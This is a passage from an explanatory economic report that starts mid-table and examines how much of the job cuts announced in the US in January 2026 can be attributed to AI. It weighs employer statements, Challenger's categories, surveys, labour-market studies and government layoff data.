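| Autodesk | About 1,000 | Spending moves to AI and cloud products | 2,124 |
| Pinterest | Fewer than 780 | Resources move to AI teams and products | 1,344 |
| Nike | 775 | Automation at distribution centers | 569 |
| Angi | About 350 | Greater efficiency from AI | 219 |

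A few small employers could easily account for the remaining 219. But the close fit doesn't prove that Challenger counted all five under AI, because other combinations of employers could produce the same total.

Nike is the most doubtful entry because it cited automation. Challenger's January table had no category for automation and listed no cuts under "possibly AI", so Challenger must have counted Nike's cuts under AI or a broader reason, such as restructuring or cost-cutting. Without Nike, 994 AI-attributed cuts would be unexplained.

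Autodesk is also uncertain, because Challenger doesn't say in its reports whether moving money into AI products is enough for a cut to count under AI. It could have filed Autodesk's cuts under restructuring, where about 4,000 cuts remain after subtracting Amazon's 16,000. Excluding Autodesk and Nike would leave 1,994 cuts unexplained, and excluding Pinterest as well would leave 2,774.

Some of the missing cuts could come from companies that got no national coverage. A larger employer could also have cited AI, but then at least one company in the table would probably belong under another reason.

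Challenger probably counted the job cuts in Dow's plan under AI. If so, Dow accounted for more than half of the cuts in January's AI total, even though its chief executive had told investors that the plan was not all about AI.

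## Which other large employers cited costs, closures or policy changes?

General Motors, Meta, Citigroup and Home Depot had some of the largest remaining job cuts of January 2026. GM blamed weak sales of electric vehicles, Meta was scaling back its work on virtual reality, Citigroup was continuing a restructuring from 2024, and Home Depot wanted a simpler head office. Together they cut about 4,400 jobs, or 4% of the January total. No public source names the employers behind most of the cuts that Challenger attributed to market conditions and closings.

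| Employer | Date | Jobs | Reason the employer gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Motors | Took effect January 5 | 1,140 | Slower adoption of electric vehicles |
| Citigroup | Week of January 12 | About 1,000 | Business needs, technology and progress in its restructuring |
| Meta | January 13 | More than 1,000, perhaps 1,500 | Moving investment from the metaverse to wearable devices |
| Home Depot | January 28 | 797 | Simpler corporate operations |

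### General Motors and the electric-vehicle tax credit

GM's layoffs were at Factory Zero, a Detroit plant that builds only electric vehicles. Until September 30, 2025, buyers of a new electric vehicle could get a federal tax credit of $7,500. Congress ended the credit in the same budget law that reduced Medicaid spending.

GM's US sales of electric vehicles then fell from 66,501 in the third quarter of 2025 to 25,219 in the fourth, partly because many people had rushed to buy before the credit ended. But sales still hadn't recovered by the third quarter of 2026, when GM sold only 25,472, according to Dnistran in *GM Is Closing Its Detroit EV Battery Plant*.

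GM cut one of the plant's two shifts because it had fewer vehicles to build. In October 2025 it said it would lay off about 1,200 people there, citing "slower near-term EV adoption and an evolving regulatory environment", according to the Associated Press' *GM lays off 1,700 workers at plants in Michigan and Ohio* (2025). Ultium Cells, which makes batteries for GM's vehicles, planned another 550 indefinite layoffs in Ohio. It also planned about 1,550 temporary ones in Ohio and Tennessee, according to WXYZ's *General Motors' January layoffs will hit Factory ZERO, Ultium facilities*.

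A GM official at first described the Detroit layoffs as temporary. But on November 20 the company gave Michigan notice of 1,140 permanent layoffs, mostly of assembly operators, according to CBS News' *General Motors invoking 1,140 layoffs at Detroit's Factory Zero*.

Challenger recorded 1,100 cuts under "EV Tax Credit Expiration" in January. It didn't name the employer, but GM is the obvious candidate. *GM cuts more than 1,100 jobs at Detroit-area EV plant* (Burke, 2026) reported the layoffs on January 7, along with the union's view that demand was the cause.

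If the entry is GM's, Challenger cited a reason that GM itself did not. GM did not mention the tax credit in its October statement or in the reason it gave Michigan. Challenger could have used "Demand Downturn" instead.

GM's plan was also more than two months old by January. Challenger attributed 7,648 job cuts in 2025 to the end of the credit. Those may already include the Detroit layoffs, in which case Challenger counted the same jobs twice.

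The sales figures are good evidence that the end of the credit hurt GM, but Factory Zero had other problems. GM had temporarily laid off workers there several times earlier in 2025, while buyers could still get the credit. The plant's models include the Hummer EV, which starts above $80,000, and the Cadillac Escalade IQ, which starts above $130,000. Electrek's *GM idles Factory Zero again, lays off 1,300 EV workers* argues that such expensive vehicles could never have kept the factory busy. A $7,500 credit is less than 10% of the Hummer's price and less than 6% of the Escalade's, so losing it probably made an existing problem worse.

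GM was still producing too much with one shift, so it stopped production again on March 16, 2026, and temporarily laid off 1,300 workers until mid-April.

By June GM had added about 50 robots to the plant that work alongside people and attach parts to vehicles. James Cotton, president of the local branch of the United Auto Workers, said the robots were taking members' jobs, according to Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* (2026). GM said they improved safety and ergonomics and kept the plant flexible and competitive. The plant's shortage of orders explains the January layoffs better than the robots do, but the robots could reduce the number of workers GM needs if it ever brings back the second shift.

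### Tariffs and lost federal funding

Challenger attributed 826 January cuts to lost federal funding and 294 to tariffs. With the electric-vehicle entry, these policy categories add up to 2,220 cuts, or 2% of the month's total.

The firm did not name any employer that cited lost funding or tariffs. Nonprofits announced 948 cuts in January, up from 54 a year earlier, so they could account for all the lost-funding cuts. Nebraska's total for the month was 294, the same as the number of cuts attributed to tariffs. One employer there may account for both numbers, though the match could be a coincidence.

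The tariff figure covers only employers that named tariffs. A manufacturer that pays more for imported parts might blame "costs" or "weak demand", and Challenger would count its cuts under that reason instead. Tariffs can also affect companies that import little. In March, Andy Challenger said tariffs and economic uncertainty had slowed digital advertising, one of several pressures on technology companies. A company that cut jobs because its advertising income fell might not mention tariffs.

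The lost-funding figure has a similar limit. Several hospitals blamed lower government payments for their January cuts, but Challenger probably counted most of those cuts under market conditions. The 2% therefore covers only the cuts that employers or Challenger explicitly tied to these policies, which may have contributed to many more.

### Meta and Citigroup

Meta and Citigroup are harder to classify because each was investing in AI or preparing its staff for it. Neither presented its January cuts as AI replacing workers.

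Meta cut jobs in Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual-reality products. Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026) reported more than 1,000 cuts, or roughly 10% of the division's 15,000 employees. Ten percent would be 1,500, so estimates of the number vary.

Meta was shifting money from the metaverse, its name for shared virtual worlds, to wearable devices. A spokesperson said it would "reinvest the savings to support the growth of wearables this year", according to KTVU's *Meta cuts over 1,000 jobs in major metaverse retreat* (2026). Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that Meta wanted a "more sustainable" virtual-reality business. He said its metaverse teams would work almost exclusively on mobile, where the potential audience was larger and growth was fastest, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Starts Cutting Jobs,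 Signaling a Broader Shift in Strategy*.

Bloomberg described the new products as AI wearables, so AI influenced where Meta put its money, but as a feature of what Meta wanted to sell. Meta cut the jobs because it was scaling back one product line in favor of another, much as Autodesk and Pinterest were doing.

Challenger most likely counted Meta's cuts under "Restructuring", which still had room for them after Amazon's, while the AI total probably didn't.

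Meta announced a much bigger round of layoffs in April. It planned to lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, and leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*). Janelle Gale, its head of human resources, linked those cuts to an effort to "run the company more efficiently". That round covered the whole company, so its causes are weak evidence of why Meta shrank one division in January.

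Citigroup said its cuts reflected current business needs, efficiency gains from technology and progress in its transformation, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Citigroup to cut around 1,000 roles as restructuring continues*. The bank didn't say how many of the jobs technology had made unnecessary, and "technology" can mean ordinary software as well as AI.

Citigroup's January cuts were part of a restructuring it began in early 2024 to remove management layers, simplify its businesses and save up to $2.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The bank aimed to cut about 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026 and had already cut more than 10,000. The January round of about 1,000 jobs was about 5% of the planned total and less than 0.5% of the bank's workforce, which National Mortgage News' *Citi to cut about 1,000 jobs this week as Fraser trims costs* puts at 227,000.

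Later that month, *As AI wipes out desk jobs* (Burleigh, 2026) reported that Citigroup was training 175,000 employees, about three-quarters of its workforce, to use AI before it changed their roles. The bank evidently expected AI to affect most of its jobs. But the training is weak evidence that AI had replaced the 1,000 employees who were leaving. The restructuring explains those cuts better, although new technology may have helped Citigroup choose which jobs to cut.

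As with GM's layoffs, Challenger may have already counted these cuts. The firm recorded 23,238 finance cuts in January 2024, enough to include the bank's entire 20,000-job plan. If that total included the full plan and Challenger added 1,000 of the same cuts in 2026, it counted those 1,000 jobs twice.

### Home Depot's office jobs

Home Depot cut office jobs but closed no stores as part of this plan. It notified Georgia of 797 layoffs, and 146 of those employees worked at its headquarters near Atlanta, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The other 651 worked entirely from home.

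Ted Decker, Home Depot's chief executive, told employees the changes would "increase our speed and agility". The company also said it was simplifying its corporate operations to support its stores better, according to FOX Business' *Home Depot cuts 800 jobs, orders corporate staff back to office*.

Home Depot also faced a weak market. High interest rates had led Americans to put off large purchases and home projects, according to Bloomberg's *Home Depot Cuts Jobs, Orders Staff to Office 5 Days a Week* (2026). Slow sales give a retailer more reason to look for savings at head office, even if it talks about agility. Challenger could reasonably have filed the cuts under either "Restructuring" or "Market/Economic Conditions".

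At the same time, Home Depot ordered its remaining corporate staff back to the office five days a week starting April 6. Some may have quit because of this, but the 797 layoffs wouldn't include them.

### The cuts under market conditions and closings

"Market/Economic Conditions" and "Closing" together accounted for 41,130 job cuts in January, or 38% of the total. The table subtracts from each category's total the cuts by employers that might belong in it, though some of those matches are guesses.

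| | Market/Economic Conditions | Closing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January total | 28,392 | 12,738 |
| Trinity Health, if Challenger misread its plan | 13,965 | |
| Hospitals that announced a number | 983 | |
| Home Depot | 797 | |
| Four closures in Michigan | | 306 |
| Amazon's grocery and convenience stores, at most | | 3,500 |
| Left with no known employer | 12,647 | 8,932 |

Even with these generous assumptions, about 21,600 cuts, or 52% of those in the two categories, have no known employer. Without the guesses about Trinity and Amazon's stores, the share rises to 95%.

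The Amazon figure is an upper limit. It equals the technology industry's total job cuts minus Amazon's corporate cuts and those at Autodesk, Pinterest and Meta, which cut at least 1,000 jobs.

The other closures with a known size are small. Great Lakes Coca-Cola Distribution was closing a site in Lansing with 161 workers, according to WARN Firehose's *Michigan Layoffs — January 2026, Week 3* (2026). WARN Firehose's *Michigan Layoffs — January 2026* (2026) lists three more closures, with 145 workers in total.

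Many employers of this size could account for the rest, without any large ones. Excluding GM, the layoffs and closures in WARN Firehose's monthly list for Michigan averaged 73 workers each. About 300 announcements of that size nationwide would cover the 21,600. International Business Times UK's *January Layoffs* counted more than 100 companies that had filed notices for January, and Challenger also includes cuts too small to require a notice.

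Closings don't help explain the January surge. Employers attributed 21% fewer job cuts to closings than in January 2025, and the total was below the 2025 average of about 16,000 a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded another 10,736 such cuts in February, so January's total for closings looks fairly ordinary.

Cuts attributed to market conditions more than tripled in January from a year earlier, then fell to 10,114 in February. Health care cuts fell by about 15,000 between the two months, which would account for most of that drop if Challenger had counted them under market conditions, consistent with the suspected Trinity error. Without the 13,965 Trinity cuts, the market conditions category would have had 14,427 cuts in January, still 77% more than a year earlier.

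Employers that gave a number account for about 59,000 of January's cuts, or 55%, which leaves roughly 49,000 with no known employer. If Challenger misread Trinity's plan, that remainder falls to about 35,000, or a third of the total.

### Industries that announced fewer cuts

Cuts fell by 50% in retail, 42% in the automotive industry and 20% in finance compared with January 2025. They also fell by about half in the food industry and from 837 to 60 in financial technology. Challenger, Gray & Christmas gave no reason for these decreases in its January release.

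Job cuts in the three large industries stayed lower beyond one month. Over January and February together, cuts were 86% lower in retail, 63% lower in finance and 38% lower in the automotive industry than in the same months of 2025.

Fewer store closures may explain much of the change in retail. The industry announced 3,226 fewer cuts than in January 2025, and cuts attributed to closings across all industries fell by a similar 3,385. But the firm doesn't publish closings by industry, so this is only a possibility.

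In the automotive industry, GM's layoffs probably made up about 40% of the 2,635 cuts, and other companies announced only about 1,500. Some suppliers had already made their cuts. Avancez and Autokinition, both in the Detroit area, scheduled a combined 276 permanent layoffs to start on December 5.

Banks could still have been cutting jobs despite a low count in finance. Citigroup had thousands of cuts left to make under its 2024 plan. If Challenger had already recorded the whole plan, the remaining cuts wouldn't add to the 2026 figures.

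## How much of the January total can be put down to AI?

Employers attributed 7% of the job cuts announced in January 2026 to AI. Counting every job in the UPS and Amazon plans as well raises the share to 49%. The real share is probably much closer to 7%, because more than half of the higher figure comes from UPS, which was cutting jobs mainly because it was giving up parcels it delivered for Amazon. But layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment, since employers seem to have responded to AI more by hiring fewer people than by laying off staff.

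### How the rule changes the answer

| Which cuts count | Cuts | Share of the January total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-attributed cuts, without Dow's 4,500 | 3,124 | 3% |
| All AI-attributed cuts | 7,624 | 7% |
| AI-attributed cuts and Amazon's 16,000 | 23,624 | 22% |
| AI-attributed cuts, Amazon's 16,000 and UPS's 30,000 | 53,624 | 49% |

The first row assumes that Challenger counted all of Dow's cuts under AI, as it probably did. If Challenger also misread Trinity Health's plan, the January total was only about 94,500, and the shares rise from 7% and 49% to 8% and 57%.

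The 7,624 figure can miss AI-related cuts because it depends on the reasons employers give. If Amazon had repeated in January what it said about AI in October 2025, Challenger might have reported an AI share of 22% for the same job cuts. Challenger also seems to give each announcement a single reason, so a company that blames weak demand first and AI second may add nothing to the AI total.

Assigning a single reason to job cuts can also inflate the AI figure, because all of Dow's cuts were probably counted under AI even though AI was only one part of the company's plan.

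The 49% figure has the same problem on a much larger scale. UPS and Amazon had both talked about automation or AI, but these were probably only secondary causes of their cuts. Much of UPS's automation consists of sorting machines, which don't necessarily use AI.

A more realistic rule would count part of each plan. If automation explains a quarter of the UPS cuts and AI explains a quarter of Amazon's, that adds 11,500 jobs to the 7,624, bringing the count to 19,124, or 18% of the January total. The UPS share is close to the higher of two rough estimates of how much automation contributed to the company's savings. The Amazon share is a guess, because the company has published nothing to support a number.

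Even with perfect information, dividing a plan's job cuts neatly by cause might be impossible. Dow may have cut some jobs only because both a slump forced it to save money and better software made it willing to work with fewer people. The slump and the software would then each have caused those cuts, and counting them under both causes would give a total higher than the number of jobs Dow cut.

The answer also depends on what counts as an AI cut. TechTarget (2026) reported that AI was behind more than 97,000 of the 127,000 tech layoffs, or 76%, that the layoff tracker Layoffs.fyi had recorded so far that year. That count includes layoffs to pay for AI investment and layoffs at companies whose markets AI had disrupted. Under that definition, Amazon's 16,000 cuts could count even if AI took over none of the work, because the savings help pay for data centers.

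### Why employers might exaggerate the role of AI

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Companies have a motive to do this because needing fewer people thanks to AI sounds like good management, while admitting to weak demand or over-hiring suggests trouble or a mistake.

When Challenger published the January figures in February 2026, Andy Challenger said it was hard to tell how much AI was affecting layoffs. He said company leaders were talking about AI and the market seemed to reward companies for mentioning it.

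*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes the same motive and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that tech executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman isn't neutral, since anger about layoffs could hurt AI companies.

In a December 2025 survey by Resume.org, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble, according to People Managing People. This is weak evidence about large employers, because hiring managers usually don't write a company's announcements to investors.

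It's less clear that investors reward these announcements. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites early reports that layoffs raised share prices, but also a more recent study in which shares fell over the following months at 56% of companies that announced staff reductions. Shares can fall because of the same problems that led to the layoffs, so the study doesn't show that investors disliked the cuts. Even if investors don't reward these announcements, executives have a motive to make them if they expect a reward.

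Critics can also point to a survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, of 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reported that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforces, but that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns on investment. If AI were already doing the work of the people who left, the companies that cut jobs should have had higher returns, although these could still come later.

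But a company that cites AI too early may be cutting jobs in advance because it sincerely expects AI to take over the work. In a Mercer survey of nearly 12,000 executives, personnel managers, investors and employees, 99% of the chief executives expected AI and automation to cause at least some reduction in staff within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. That figure would include anyone who expected even a small reduction, and only 32% of executives thought their organizations were good at combining human labor with AI.

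Cuts made in anticipation of what AI will do fall between AI washing and replacement. Some of those jobs would still exist if nobody expected anything of AI, so it's fair to say AI played a part. But the cuts are evidence of what managers believe about AI, and managers who are wrong may have to hire again.

### Why employers might play it down

Employers also have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analyzed millions of job-satisfaction reviews along with companies' financial results, AI investments and layoff announcements. They found that job cuts made employees feel worse about AI, and that employees' feelings about AI were among the strongest predictors of whether it made a company more productive. An employer that wants its remaining staff to use AI therefore has a good reason not to blame layoffs on it.

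Naming AI can also create legal duties, as it could have done under the nurses' new contract at Montefiore.

Several governments want employers to say more:

- **California** will require larger employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, and it doesn't change the existing penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It takes effect in July 2027.
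- **Connecticut** has required employers since October 2026 to address in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.
- **New York** lawmakers passed a bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. In August its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).
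- **In Congress**, a bill from a Democratic and a Republican senator would have companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

Josh Hawley, the bill's Republican sponsor, has said that AI "is already replacing American workers" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Politicians in both parties have taken up the subject, so a company that gives AI as a reason for job cuts risks public anger as well as more paperwork.

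Disclosure laws could make announcements less informative. Andy Challenger said in August that companies would become "even more careful in their announcements" as regulations took shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. Naming AI can please investors but put off employees, so a company might reasonably emphasize it on an earnings call and leave it out of a message to staff.

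### What New York employers told the state

Since March 2025, New York's form for WARN notices has asked employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who say yes tick a box and name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none cited AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported in February that the companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI.

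The zero is hard to take literally. The question covers any kind of automation that contributed to the cuts, and at least one of the more than 160 companies had probably handed some of the work to software or machines. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until employers get clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer.

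The result is still a reason not to take corporate announcements at face value. If AI were a leading cause of layoffs, some employers should have ticked the box, even with vague instructions. Employers are either exaggerating AI's role in public or hiding it from the state, and it's impossible to tell from the form which.

The form also says little about January's biggest plan. UPS meant to shrink through buyouts and attrition, which don't normally require a WARN notice.

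### What executives and workers report

Surveys avoid some of these incentives, because an executive who fills one in isn't speaking to investors or staff. The most useful one for January, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), covered 734 US financial executives near the end of 2025. The main group of 603 answered between November 11 and December 16, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), so the survey recorded what companies expected just before the January announcements.

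The executives reported that AI had hardly changed total employment in 2025. Those at companies with 500 or more workers expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% on average in 2026, while those at smaller companies expected a slight increase. Half of the companies said AI would not replace any roles, 44% described at least some replacement and 6% weren't sure.

The answers, weighted to represent the whole economy, imply that AI would reduce US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 262,000 to 741,000. About three-quarters of the losses would be in finance and in services that employ highly skilled workers.

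Spread evenly over the year, 502,000 jobs is about 42,000 a month. That is more than five times January's AI-attributed cuts, though less than the total of 53,624 when UPS and Amazon are included. The comparison is loose because the executives were forecasting total employment, so their figure includes vacancies that companies leave unfilled and subtracts jobs that AI creates. But it suggests that Challenger's AI category could be missing many AI-related cuts, even if some of the cuts it includes don't belong there.

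It also suggests that companies linking their January cuts to AI were mostly acting on what they expected AI to do. Large companies had seen almost no effect from AI on their headcounts a few weeks earlier.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys businesses in its region, and in August 2026 it found that no manufacturers had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. Among service firms that use AI, 4% had done so and about 13% said AI had led them to hire more people, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*.

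The share of service firms reporting AI layoffs fell from 10% in 2024 to 1% in 2025, according to the New York Fed, and later rose to 4%. In the 2025 survey, 13% of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI within six months, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025). The 4% covers a later period, so it isn't an exact test of that forecast, but firms do seem to expect more AI layoffs than they carry out.

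These percentages count firms, not jobs. If the 4% included a few very large employers, the number of workers affected could still be substantial.

Workers' survey answers suggest that a small share of them have lost jobs to AI, though that share still amounts to a large number of people. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

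In a labor force of about 170 million, 3% would be roughly 5 million people. Challenger counted only 184,538 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 through July 2026. The 3% represents fewer than 40 respondents, and people who lose a job often can't know why, so 5 million is probably too high. But the gap is so wide that Challenger could be missing many cases even if most of those respondents were wrong.

### Employment in jobs exposed to AI

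Economists can also study AI's effect without relying on anyone's explanation for job cuts. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI can do, or by how much people use AI for it, and compare employment in the most and least exposed ones.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, using monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for company-wide changes. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, and excluding tech companies didn't change the result.

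A company with weak sales may cut every kind of job. The researchers compared workers who were more and less exposed to AI at the same companies, so weak sales alone can't easily explain the gap between the two groups.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates whose majors were most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

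Studies of workers of all ages find a much smaller effect. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people did with the AI model Claude. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, but they detected no effect on employment.

They concluded that employers were holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that companies adjusted employment more than pay. The difference in age groups may explain part of the disagreement about employment, since a fall among workers in their early twenties could easily be too small to show in the total for an occupation.

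A 2025 study by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no clear disruption of the overall labor market since ChatGPT's release. Baslandze and colleagues consider their modest estimates consistent with this finding, and point out that effects of this size may be hard to see in national statistics. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the figures showed no sign of AI taking over jobs on a large scale.

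This research gives little support to the 49% figure. UPS planned most of its cuts among drivers and package handlers, and these studies don't find an effect in that kind of work. Amazon's office jobs are a better match, but the decline in the studies is among people starting their careers, while Amazon said it was removing layers of management, where most people have experience. AI could have affected some of Amazon's junior roles, but the company has not said how many of those it cut.

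### Jobs that employers never fill

If AI mainly hurts people looking for their first job, much of its effect won't appear in a layoff count. An employer that doesn't replace an analyst who leaves, or hires five graduates instead of ten, usually has no layoffs to announce.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The total was about 31.9 million, down about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

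The researchers also found that in the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in industries where AI use was widespread, but had hardly changed across the wider economy.

AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mentioned higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Over-hiring during that boom best explains Amazon's cuts.

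The size of the gap also depends heavily on the trend used to measure it. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year for a group of white-collar industries. This gave a shortfall of about 3 million jobs, twice the later estimate, though Levanon also attributed most of it to employers not opening positions or replacing workers who left.

Challenger attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI from 2023 through November 2026. If AI caused even a fifth of the 1.5 million missing jobs, that would be 300,000 jobs, more than Challenger's total. So AI could have had a considerably larger effect on the job market than its share of January's layoffs suggests.

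### How stated reasons changed after January

AI was the fifth most common reason for job cuts in January, but it was the most common in every month from March through July. The table uses Challenger's totals, including the March figure from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* and the May figure from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *AI Drives May Cuts to 97,006, Highest May Total Since 2020* (2026). The AI figures for February, April, June and August–September are calculated from running totals and published percentages.

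| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,100–4,900 | 8–10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | About 21,700 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
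| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Technology companies drove the rise in the spring. They announced 38,242 cuts in May, their most since August 2024. Financial technology companies announced another 5,731, citing AI for most of them.

In November, by contrast, Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate both gave AI as one of their reasons for cutting jobs, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Consumer products companies and insurers together announced 22,518 cuts that month, so they could account for nearly all of the cuts attributed to AI.

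### Did the technology change, or the messaging?

The monthly figures are too uneven to reflect changes in what AI can do. AI-attributed cuts fell by 97% between May and October, even though AI tools didn't get worse, then rose more than sixteenfold in November. The total depends on which large companies announce cuts in a given month and what reasons they give.

Some of those plans also run for years. Procter & Gamble's lasts until 2030, so its November announcement reflects what the company expects from automation more than what it has already done. If Challenger counted the whole plan under AI, as it probably did with Dow's, that forecast made up most of that month's AI figure.

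Some evidence also suggests that employers were relabeling cuts they would have made anyway. In the first five months of 2026, they announced 397,755 cuts, only slightly more than the 385,859 in the same months of 2024. But they attributed 87,714 of the 2026 cuts to AI, compared with fewer than 17,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined. Cuts for all other reasons combined must therefore have fallen by at least 58,000. Relabeling would produce this pattern, though other causes of layoffs may actually have eased as AI became more important.

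Total job cuts in the technology industry rose by 66% from the first five months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, which is hard to explain by companies just describing their cuts differently. Tech companies may have cut more jobs because AI was doing more of the work, because they needed to pay for AI investment, or both. Amazon's 16,000 cuts, which Challenger didn't count under AI, made up about a third of the increase.

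The New York Fed's surveys also suggest a real change, since the share of AI-using service firms reporting AI layoffs rose from 1% to 4% in a year. But 4% is still a small share, and the figure was higher in 2024, when the tools were much less capable.

Andy Challenger said in June that companies were "already acting on" AI, and in August he pointed to the change in their messaging. Both explanations are probably right. AI improved and more companies used it, which gave them more reason to plan for fewer staff. But the share of cuts attributed to AI rose from 7% in January to 40% in May, which is too fast for the technology alone to explain. Much of the rise probably came from a few large tech employers becoming more willing to name AI.

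## Did the announced cuts become lost jobs?

Many of the announced cuts became lost jobs, often months later, but they were not visible in national employment figures. US employers lay off or dismiss between 1.5 million and 1.9 million people in a typical month, so 108,435 planned cuts would be hard to detect even if employers made all of them. Layoffs were slightly lower in 2026 than in 2025, and the unemployment rate fell.

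### National layoffs in 2026

The table compares Challenger's totals with the government's figures. The layoffs column comes from JOLTS and includes people whom employers dismissed individually.

| Month in 2026 | Announced cuts | Layoffs and discharges | Change in payroll jobs | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 108,435 | 1,660,000 | +160,000 | 4.3% |
| February | 48,307 | 1,714,000 | −156,000 | 4.4% |
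| March | 60,620 | 1,867,000 | +214,000 | 4.3% |
| April | 83,387 | 1,667,000 | +148,000 | 4.3% |
| May | 97,006 | 1,761,000 | +63,000 | 4.3% |
| June | 45,849 | 1,785,000 | +31,000 | 4.2% |
| July | 33,429 | 1,702,000 | −10,000 | 4.1% |
| August | 96,162 (with September) | 1,768,000 | +186,000 | 4.1% |
| September | See August | 1,641,000 | +3,000 | 4.2% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,567,000 | +144,000 | 4.1% |
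| November | 75,321 | Not yet published | −6,000 | 4.0% |

The revised payroll and unemployment figures come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The January layoff figure comes from YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026) and includes a later revision. The February and March figures are derived from Khaleej Times' *US job openings drop in March; hires increase sharply* (2026), and those for April through September are from FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026). Carter's *Job Market* (2026) reports the first estimate for October.

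January's announced cuts equal 6.5% of the layoffs that took place that month. Employers laid off about 54,000 people a day, so the Challenger total equals about two days of layoffs.

The normal level is so high because most layoffs are too small or routine for anyone to announce. Construction companies laid off 157,000 people in July alone, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026). Challenger recorded only 2,553 construction cuts in the first seven months of the year. Employers also hired 5.3 million people in January, while 5.1 million left or lost their jobs, according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

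In the JOLTS survey, a monthly change in layoffs must be at least 237,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). Even if employers had carried out all 108,435 January cuts in one month, on top of their usual layoffs, the increase would not have been statistically significant. Revisions to the survey's estimates can also be as large as the Challenger total. The first estimate for August, in FRED's earlier update, was 1,641,000, and a month later it was 127,000 higher.

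Many of the announced cuts wouldn't appear as layoffs in JOLTS, which counts quits and retirements separately. UPS planned to shrink through attrition and buyouts. If Challenger misread Trinity Health's plan, about 13,000 of the other cuts it counted never existed.

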